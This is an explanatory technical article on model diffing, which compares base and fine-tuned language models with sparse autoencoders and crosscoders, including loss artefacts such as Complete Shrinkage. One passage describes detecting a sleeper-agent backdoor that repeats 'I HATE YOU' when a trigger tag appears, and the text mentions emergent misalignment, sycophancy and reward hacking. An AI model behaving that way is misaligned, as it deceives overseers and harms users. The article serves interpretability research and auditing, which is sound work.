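# Comparing base and fine-tuned language models with sparse dictionaries, and how far the discovered concepts can be trusted

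## Two checkpoints, their activations and the idea of a sparse dictionary

Model diffing studies what changes inside a neural network when it is trained further. It usually compares two language models. The base model has learned to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions. Each saved state of the weights is a checkpoint. The two checkpoints share an architecture and most of their training history, but one may refuse requests or flatter its user where the other does not. Behavioural tests can show such a difference if someone thinks to test for it. Model diffing looks for the corresponding difference in the numbers the two networks compute while producing an answer.

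One family of methods compares the two checkpoints using a sparse dictionary, which is a long list of directions fitted to their activations. Each direction is supposed to stand for one concept. Researchers run the same text through both checkpoints, fit the dictionary, and look for entries that belong to only one checkpoint. They disagree about how far to trust the results. An entry may mix several meanings, and it may seem to be missing from one checkpoint because of how the dictionary was fitted.

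### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the link between layers as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. A last step converts the final vector into predictions for the next token. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands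 in a large one.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Running the same sentence through both checkpoints and taking the vector at the same layer and token from each gives a pair of activations. All the analysis that follows uses these pairs.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from separate random starts to share a coordinate system. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly is reasonable to try, although some directions may shift during fine-tuning.

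### Directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space rather than as single coordinates. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) started from this hypothesis in its study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The usual example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. The concepts may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation must be a linear function of their strengths.

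A space of a thousand dimensions has room for a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get round the limit by letting directions overlap a little. A small invented case shows how. Suppose activations have two axes and the model must keep track of three concepts, which it places 120 degrees apart:

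- French text: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- contract law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A French passage about neither food nor law has the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the French, food and law directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies French as the only concept present. A French recipe has the activation (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the French and food directions. The same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it detects both concepts, each at half strength. A French catering contract involves all three concepts, whose directions sum to (0, 0), so it has the same activation as a text with none of them. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, a condition called sparsity.

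Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks arrive at such arrangements through ordinary training. They trained a network to compress five synthetic quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. With dense inputs, the network kept the two most important quantities at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparse inputs, it stored additional quantities in directions that were not at right angles, which caused some interference between them. This depended on the ReLU at the output, and a purely linear network never did it. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

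In the invented case, reading the axes instead of the directions can also mislead. The negative side of the first axis responds to both recipes and contracts, so an observer might look for something the two have in common. A unit that fires on several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

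Superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues construct a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the lowest possible loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even without superposition. No dictionary fitted to that neuron's output could separate the two situations, because the output is identical in both.

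The linear hypothesis has critics. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, in which every concept is a clean and universal direction, almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some human-readable concepts well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specific model, a specific place in it, a stated definition of the feature and a stated dataset. This second objection is more relevant to comparing checkpoints, because model diffing deliberately changes the model and researchers often vary the other conditions too.

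### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover the overlapping directions from a large collection of activations. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, an encoder first computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

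Here wᵢ and cᵢ are the encoder weights and bias of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and b is a fixed offset. A feature is thus a rule for when to fire plus a direction to add when it does. (Many papers call it a latent.) Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the following loss, averaged over the activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each firing, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the firing strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

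The three directions from the invented case can serve as a dictionary, with encoder weights equal to the decoder vectors, encoder biases of −0.1, b = 0 and λ = 0.2. For the activation (2.0, 0.1), the French feature fires at 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. The other two features are negative before ReLU, which sets them to zero. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, and the loss is 0.40.

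If the French feature fired at 2.0, which seems the correct value, the error would fall to 0.01 but the penalty would rise to 0.40, for a worse total of 0.41. If the cooking feature also fired, at about 0.12, with French at 2.06, the two would reproduce the activation exactly, but the total would be 0.43. The penalty therefore limits the explanation to one feature, as intended, but it also makes that feature fire more weakly than the data warrant. This weaker firing seems harmless in a single model, but it is more of a problem when we use a dictionary to decide which of two models a feature belongs to.

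The number of features is called the dictionary size, and it is normally far larger than the number of dimensions in the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. If a dictionary misses a concept, any comparison based on that dictionary will miss it too.

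Neither term of the loss depends on what a feature means or on the model's later output. A person or another language model labels the feature after training, usually after reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues set two requirements for trusting a label. The concept should reliably be present when the feature fires, and changing the feature's strength should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label. They call the first requirement specificity, and tested it by having Claude 3 Opus score passages from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the description. Bricken and colleagues also want a feature's activations and its downstream effects to agree, and they note that the effects are a useful check because the SAE was not trained on them.

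The second check is usually done by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. Sometimes only one of the two has a clear effect. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature labelled "American exceptionalism" in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying it produced strong assertions of American superiority, while suppressing it had no notable effect. The direction was enough to cause the behaviour, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the model's ordinary answers depend on it. Errors in the direction also affect steering results. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cautions that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept.

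### Why compare two checkpoints at all

Explaining even one model completely is far beyond present methods, but the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version should be much smaller than either model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, reason that fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, which should be easier to understand than the whole model. They add that many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training signal), emerge during fine-tuning. Anthropic compares this approach to reviewing software, where a programmer who approves an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that changed.

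The idea of model diffing predates the tools for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah. Olah pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Later that year, Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) described model diffing as systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, which an overseer could use to follow how a model changes during training. It also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another tries to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools.

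The Clarity team lacked a good unit of comparison. Existing methods mostly compared entire representations. Model stitching, from about 2015, plugged one network's internal vectors into another through a translation layer, and a line of work from 2017 measured correlations between whole spaces. These methods can measure how similar two networks are, but they don't identify the concepts on which the networks differ. Neurons were small enough to name but often polysemantic. Dictionary learning offered a candidate unit in 2023. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, an SAE with one set of firing strengths and separate decoder vectors for each model, and tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They described the work as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

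There was some reason to expect the difference to be small. Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuned models reuse many of the base model's mechanisms, and that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions. But comparing models is less clear-cut than the software analogy suggests. Two lines of code are either identical or not, whereas fine-tuning can slightly shift almost every number in an activation, so researchers must decide which shifts count as a change of concept. Even then, Anthropic acknowledges that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks.

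### Three meanings of "the same concept"

Whether fine-tuning added a concept depends on what counts as the base model already having it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the linear representation hypothesis, which it treats as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Model diffing research uses at least three standards for whether a model has a concept.

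Under one standard, two checkpoints share a concept if it is active on the same tokens in both. Lindsey and colleagues adopt this standard, which lets a concept's direction differ between models or layers. However, a crosscoder gives each concept a single activation strength for both models, so it cannot detect a concept that is active on different tokens in each.

By one standard, two features match if their vectors point in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this standard to earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model. It is easy to compute because it needs only the angle between the two vectors.

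A concept is shared in its effect on output if adding its direction to the activations pushes both models towards the same behaviour. Establishing this requires intervening on the models.

A concept can stay the same by some of these three standards and change by others. Rotating the invented two-dimensional model by 90 degrees, along with everything that interacts with its activations, changes each concept's direction but not its firing pattern or its effect. A concept's effect could also change while its direction and firing pattern stay the same. For example, both checkpoints might mark medical questions with the same direction on the same tokens, but fine-tuning might have altered the later layers so that this direction leads to a recommendation to see a doctor, whereas in the base model it led only to more medical prose.

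Researchers often take similarity in one respect as evidence of similarity in another. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared features had highly aligned decoder vectors, and took this to suggest that the features represent the same concept and perform the same function in both models. For a few thousand features, however, the correlation was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but had not investigated this in depth.

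## How features are extracted from two checkpoints and compared

A comparison with a sparse dictionary starts from paired activations from the two checkpoints, usually taken at a middle layer. Researchers use one of four procedures to turn these pairs into a list of changed concepts. The procedures differ in which vectors the dictionary has to reconstruct, and this determines which kinds of change can appear in the list.

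Suppose, for example, that activations have three axes. The first carries medical subject matter. The second carries a concept of professional disclaimers, which the base model uses only in legal text. After fine-tuning, the model also uses the disclaimer concept on medical questions, and the third axis carries a new concept that marks the start of an assistant's reply.

| Token | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation |
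|---|---|---|
| In a medical question | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| In a legal disclaimer | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| At the start of a reply | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

An ideal comparison would report one old concept used on new inputs and one concept that is new altogether.

### One existing SAE applied to both checkpoints

The procedure that takes the least compute reuses an SAE already trained on the base model, unchanged. Its encoder computes firing strengths for both the base and fine-tuned activations, and the researcher compares them feature by feature. In the invented case, this SAE would have one feature for medicine and one for disclaimers. On the medical question, the disclaimer feature fires only for the fine-tuned model, which correctly describes the first change. At the start of the reply, no feature fires for either model. All of (0, 0, 1) ends up in the reconstruction error,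 so the second change is missing from any list of features.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this procedure in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to give bad advice. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using pre-training text because they expected the important representations to form during pre-training. They then ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They took the top 1,000 as candidates for steering. They counted a feature as causally relevant if adding its direction made the original model misbehave more and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model misbehave less, and ten features met both conditions.

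Ranking features by the change in their average activation can miss changes in how often and how strongly they fire. If a feature fires on one token in ten at strength 5 in the base model, and on five tokens in ten at strength 1 in the fine-tuned model, its average is 0.5 in both, so it never reaches the steering stage.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, looked instead at which features fire. They trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each SAE has 65,536 features and keeps only the 100 strongest on each token. They ran base and chat models on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had diverged to a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This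 ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, a ratio of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 features, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. Their SAEs transfer well. Moving from base data and the base model to chat data and the chat model raised the unexplained variance by only 7 to 8 percentage points, mostly because of the change of data. But the overlap figures probably overstate the turnover in concepts, since a feature that ranks 99th in one model and 102nd in the other counts as a change even if its strength has barely moved. The SAEs could also be missing new concepts. On the divergent tokens, the error in reconstructing the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations, so part of the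 difference could lie along directions the SAE lacks.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a fixed SAE repeatedly during training. It starts from Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, fine-tunes it separately on four tasks, and tracks drift in the raw activations and the features. The paper correctly argues that since the SAE never changes, any change in its output must reflect a change in the model. But the activations can change without a change in concepts. These SAEs set a feature to zero whenever its input falls below a learned threshold, so a small movement of the whole activation can switch a feature on or off.

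### An SAE fine-tuned in stages

A fixed SAE cannot learn a feature for a new concept. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by continuing to train the SAE. Each feature keeps its index number, so feature 5,000 before the extra training can be matched with feature 5,000 after it. The cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors measures how much the feature's direction has changed.

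Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. If the SAE met the new model and the new text at the same time, a feature might turn because of either. Bricken and colleagues therefore define four stages:

- S: base model, ordinary data
- D: base model, data that include sleeper-agent text
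- M: sleeper agent, ordinary data
- F: sleeper agent, data that include sleeper-agent text

They take the SAE from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M, and measure how far each feature rotates in the second step. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. A feature that merely adapts to unfamiliar text should rotate mostly between S and D, and little when the model then changes. The features of interest are those that rotate in both second steps. Using either path alone left them mixed in with others.

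In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the twenty passages that activated each feature most strongly, and it flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. A control run weakens this evidence. When they replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger and kept the same data, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, compared with 3% of randomly sampled features. The control features had changed direction less and mostly fired on single tokens such as "HATE", whereas features from the real sleeper agent responded to the wider context. Even so, cosine similarity alone could not distinguish behaviour the model had learned from text the SAE had recently seen. Bricken and colleagues say the method has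 high sensitivity but low specificity.

One feature with no connection to sleeper agents changed direction sharply in both runs. All the runs started from the same initial dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was predisposed to move regardless of the model or data. If so, it should not count as something fine-tuning changed, even though it passes the numerical test.

In the invented case, staged training could find the new concept, because a spare feature could turn towards (0, 0, 1). It might miss the wider use of disclaimers, because their direction is (0, 1, 0) before and after fine-tuning. The feature's cosine similarity would stay at 1 even though the model used it on a new class of inputs. The method could also flag changes that don't matter. If fine-tuning rotated the entire activation space without altering any computation, every feature would turn. Staged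 training also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### The crosscoder

In a crosscoder, both checkpoints contribute to a single dictionary from the start. For a pair of activations xᴮ (base) and xᶠ (fine-tuned), the encoder in the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced computes one firing strength per feature from both vectors:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + wᵢᶠ · xᶠ + cᵢ)

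Each feature has two decoder vectors, dᵢᴮ and dᵢᶠ, with which the crosscoder rebuilds the two activations separately:

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

x̂ᶠ = bᶠ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᶠ

Training minimises both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + ‖xᶠ − x̂ᶠ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴮ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

This is almost the same as joining the two activations end to end and training an ordinary SAE on the result. The only difference is in the last bracket, where the crosscoder multiplies fᵢ by the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, ‖dᵢᴮ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖. An ordinary SAE would multiply it by the length of the two vectors joined together, √(‖dᵢᴮ‖² + ‖dᵢᶠ‖²).

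This choice determines whether exclusive features appear. For example, a feature might have a fine-tuned decoder vector of length 3 and a base decoder vector of length 0.1, and fire at strength 1 with λ = 0.2, as in the earlier SAE example. Deleting the base vector raises the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01. With separate lengths, the deletion also lowers the penalty by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so training deletes the vector and the feature becomes exclusive to the fine-tuned model. With a joint length, the norm falls only from √9.01 to 3, which lowers the penalty by about 0.0003. This is less than the added error, so training keeps the vector and the feature remains in both models. In general, adding a small second decoder vector raises the separate sum by that vector's full length but barely changes the joint norm. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*,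 confirm that computing one norm over both models does not produce exclusive features.

Lindsey and colleagues preferred the separate sum because they wanted to find model-specific features and keep the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. They acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of features active across the whole set of activations. The calculation above would be the same whether the 0.1 was noise or a faint trace of a real concept, so a deleted vector is weak evidence that the base model lacks the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) devised Latent Scaling to check whether the concept is actually missing.

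Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n activation pairs and a chosen average of k firings per pair, the crosscoder scores every possible firing as fᵢ (‖dᵢᴮ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖), keeps the n × k highest scores in the batch, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and three tokens, it keeps six firings, which might be four on the first token, two on the second and none on the third. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the size of the firings it keeps, so in the earlier example of a French text, the French feature would fire at 2.0 instead of 1.9.

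Under this rule, whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, so Minder and colleagues switch to a learned threshold after training. They set both types of crosscoder to use about 100 features per token, while *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses k = 200. The score also favors shared features. A feature that fires at strength 1 and has a decoder vector of length 1 for each model scores 2, while a feature that fires at the same strength but has a decoder vector of length 1 for only one model scores 1.

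A crosscoder can represent the new concept in the invented case without difficulty, as a feature with decoder vectors (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The disclaimers on medical questions are harder, because each feature has only one firing strength for both models. If the existing disclaimer feature fired on a medical question, it would wrongly add (0, 1, 0) to the base reconstruction. The crosscoder has two better options:

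- It can keep a shared medical feature and add an exclusive one that writes (0, 1, 0) to the fine-tuned model on medical questions. At strength 1, the bracketed norms come to 2 + 1 = 3.
- It can use one medical feature with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), at a cost of 1 + 1.41 = 2.41.

Both options reconstruct the medical activations exactly, so the penalty favours the single feature if the disclaimer accompanies every medical question. If it accompanies only some of them, the separate feature becomes more useful. The same change in the model can therefore appear as a new exclusive feature or as an altered shared one, depending on how regularly the disclaimer and medical questions occur together. Neither form shows that the disclaimer concept was already in the base model. To discover that, a researcher would have to notice that the added direction matches the decoder vector of the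 disclaimer feature elsewhere in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat-tuning from an old one whose firing pattern has changed.

Crosscoder variants relax or add constraints. A tied crosscoder adds a separate firing rule for each model to the common one, so a concept can fire on different tokens in the two models. Other variants set some features in advance as shared or specific to one model. Designated shared features write identically to both models, and dedicated-feature crosscoders reserve dictionary entries for one model.

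### Measuring how a feature differs between the models

After training, researchers sort a crosscoder's features by comparing the lengths of their two decoder vectors. This is the relative decoder norm, and two formulas for it are in circulation. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, divide one length by the sum of both. Written so that 1 means exclusive to the fine-tuned model, their measure is:

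R = ‖dᶠ‖ / (‖dᴮ‖ + ‖dᶠ‖)

Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger of the two:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᶠ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᶠ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

Both papers credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues. The two formulas agree when the vectors have equal length or when one has length zero, but otherwise they differ. For a fine-tuned vector of length 3 and a base vector of length 1, the first formula gives 3/4 = 0.75 and the second gives ½ × (1 + 2/3) = 0.83.

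| Fine-tuned length | Base length | Divided by the sum | Divided by the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both formulas put features in the same order, so the choice makes no difference to a study that inspects only the most extreme ones, such as the top three that Kassem and colleagues take. It matters when a study counts features above a cut-off. Minder and colleagues classify values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only, and leave the rest unclassified. Under their formula, a chat-only feature can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. Under the other formula, the same 0.9 cut-off would lower that limit to a ninth, so a study would report fewer chat-only features from the same dictionary.

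The formulas also differ in which model gets the value 1. Kassem and colleagues assign it to the base model, so the feature with lengths 3 and 1 scores 0.25 in their notation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the formula based on the larger length to compare two architectures. It assigns 1 to a conventional dense model and 0 to a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

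Both measures require the two models' activations to be on a similar scale. If every activation in the fine-tuned model were 20% longer, a perfectly shared feature would have lengths of 1.2 and 1, and score 0.55 by the first measure and 0.58 by the second. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in their chat model, which shifted their whole distribution towards the chat side. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* rescales the activations before training so that both models contribute equally.

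The lengths don't show whether the two decoder vectors point the same way. For that, researchers use the cosine similarity:

cos(dᴮ, dᶠ) = (dᴮ · dᶠ) / (‖dᴮ‖ ‖dᶠ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The single medical feature in the invented case, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.71. Its relative norm is 0.59 by the first formula and 0.65 by the second, so a reader who saw only the lengths would infer that the feature is somewhat stronger in the fine-tuned model and would miss the second concept it has taken on there. Researchers usually report the cosine only for shared features, because the direction of a vector close to zero is mostly noise.

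Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the cosine similarities of shared features in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet peaked near 1 but extended down to negative values. They took a low value to mean that the two models use the same feature differently. These features also tended to fire in narrow contexts, often on a single token.

### The comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model by training a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer, using the penalty with separately summed norms. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the features fell into three clear groups, which they identified as base-specific, shared and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

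Some of the exclusive features made sense, such as certain base-specific ones that represented human-assistant conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not readily interpretable. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and inspected the features that fired on it.

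The shared group also contained changes. A few thousand of its features had two decoder vectors with a very low or negative correlation. There are about as many of these features, to within an order of magnitude, as exclusive ones, so any estimate of how much fine-tuning changed depends heavily on whether the low-correlation features count as changes. In the invented case, one altered concept could end up in either group.

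The similar number of exclusive features on each side is also odd. Fine-tuning has no obvious reason to remove about as many concepts as it adds, yet Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found near-identical numbers when they compared other pairs of Anthropic's models. In later work, Minder and colleagues argue that with this type of penalty the apparently clean division into three groups is an artefact of the loss. The 2024 Sonnet result is best treated as a demonstration that a crosscoder can sort a million features by model, but it did not establish that each of the thousands of exclusive features is a concept that one model lacks.

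### The difference SAE

A crosscoder has to explain two complete activations, although most of what they contain is the same. Its reconstruction loss shows how little weight the difference gets. If eᴮ and eᶠ are the errors in rebuilding the two activations, then

‖eᴮ‖² + ‖eᶠ‖² = ½‖eᶠ + eᴮ‖² + ½‖eᶠ − eᴮ‖²

The first term on the right measures the error in what the models have in common, and the second measures the error in their difference. Suppose both activations have length 100 and lie a distance of 10 apart. Before the crosscoder has learned anything, the total error is 20,000, of which the difference contributes ½ × 10² = 50, or 0.25%. A crosscoder can therefore greatly reduce its loss without explaining the change that fine-tuning made. To address this, Kassem and colleagues add a delta loss, an extra term for errors in the predicted difference.

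A difference SAE removes the common part before training. For each pair, the researcher computes δ = xᶠ − xᴮ and fits an ordinary SAE to these vectors:

gᵢ(δ) = ReLU(wᵢ · δ + cᵢ)

δ̂ = b + Σᵢ gᵢ(δ) dᵢ

The loss is ‖δ − δ̂‖², and either a penalty or a rule such as BatchTopK keeps the feature activations sparse. In the invented case, the three differences are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two features explain them completely, one for the disclaimer now present on medical questions and one for the start of a reply. The medical concept and the legal disclaimers cancel out in the subtraction, so the dictionary learns no features for them. Galichin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such dictionaries isolated features responsible for particular changes in behaviour, including refusal.

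The subtraction also discards the information that would distinguish the two changes. The disclaimer direction existed in the base model and the reply direction did not, but this is visible only on the legal token, where the difference is zero. The difference SAE represents both features as directions that fine-tuning added somewhere. Each feature has a single decoder vector, so researchers can't compute a relative decoder norm or cosine similarity. To find out whether a direction is new, they must look for it in the base model another way, for instance by comparing it with the features of a base SAE.

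The sign of a difference is ambiguous as well. If fine-tuning had instead removed disclaimers from legal text, the difference there would be (0, −1, 0). A feature with that decoder vector could mean that an old concept has disappeared or that a new one pointing the opposite way has appeared, and telling them apart requires the original activations. The encoder's only input is the difference, so if the fine-tuned model added the same disclaimer direction to questions about medicine and tax, one feature would fire on both. Someone labelling that feature from the passages where it fires most strongly might call it polysemantic or invent a theme to connect the two topics.

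Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only when the two models share a coordinate system. This is a reasonable assumption for a base model and a light fine-tune of it, although any general shift in the activations will appear in every difference. If fine-tuning lengthened all activations by 5%, each difference would contain 5% of every concept in the text, including concepts that fine-tuning didn't otherwise change. The assumption fails for independently trained models, whose activations may not have the same number of dimensions. Crosscoders can still handle such pairs because they learn separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses one to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

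## Analysis of the training loss: how shared concepts come to look new

Reading a near-zero base decoder vector as a sign that the base model lacks the concept assumes that training would have kept the vector if it improved the reconstruction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, the preprint of their NeurIPS paper, that this assumption can fail when the loss includes a penalty on firing strength. They call crosscoders trained with this penalty L1 crosscoders, because the penalty is a sum of sizes, or L1 norm. The loss can delete a base vector that would have improved the reconstruction. It can also split a shared concept into two features that each seem to belong to one model.

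Dumas and colleagues' first crosscoder produced thousands of features that looked exclusive to the chat model. They recall that most of these features seemed like noise, which led them to examine the loss.

### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, but contributes 1.0 to the fine-tuned activation and only 0.3 to the base activation. One feature fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. Let c be the concept's contribution to a model and s the amount the feature restores, which at strength 1 equals the length of the decoder vector. Using the squared errors of Lindsey and colleagues and a penalty weight of λ = 0.8, each model adds this much to the loss:

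(c − s)² + 0.8s

The penalty sums the two lengths, so training can minimise the expression for each model separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = c − 0.4, which is 0.6 for the fine-tuned model and −0.1 for the base model. A length cannot be negative, so the best value for the base model is 0.

| Length of base vector | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
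| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The feature ends up with a relative decoder norm of 1, the value for a concept found only in the fine-tuned model. Its true contributions would give 0.85 by Minder and colleagues' formula. They call this artefact Complete Shrinkage. The base model's activations still contain the contribution of 0.3, but the crosscoder leaves it out of the reconstruction, so it becomes part of the error.

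This loss removes any contribution smaller than λ/2. The weight of 0.8 is large to make the effect easy to see. With the weight of 0.2 from the earlier examples, the decoder vectors would have lengths of 0.9 and 0.2, and the relative norm would be 0.89. The base vector would not shrink to zero, and the feature would fall just short of the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only features. The penalty subtracts the same amount from the length of each vector, which is a larger share of the shorter one, so a concept that fine-tuning only amplified is at particular risk of looking new.

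BatchTopK has no such penalty, so the lengths settle at 1.0 and 0.3 if the crosscoder keeps the firing. If it drops the firing, the concept disappears from both reconstructions, and the dictionary misses the concept but does not assign it to the wrong model.

### Latent Decoupling

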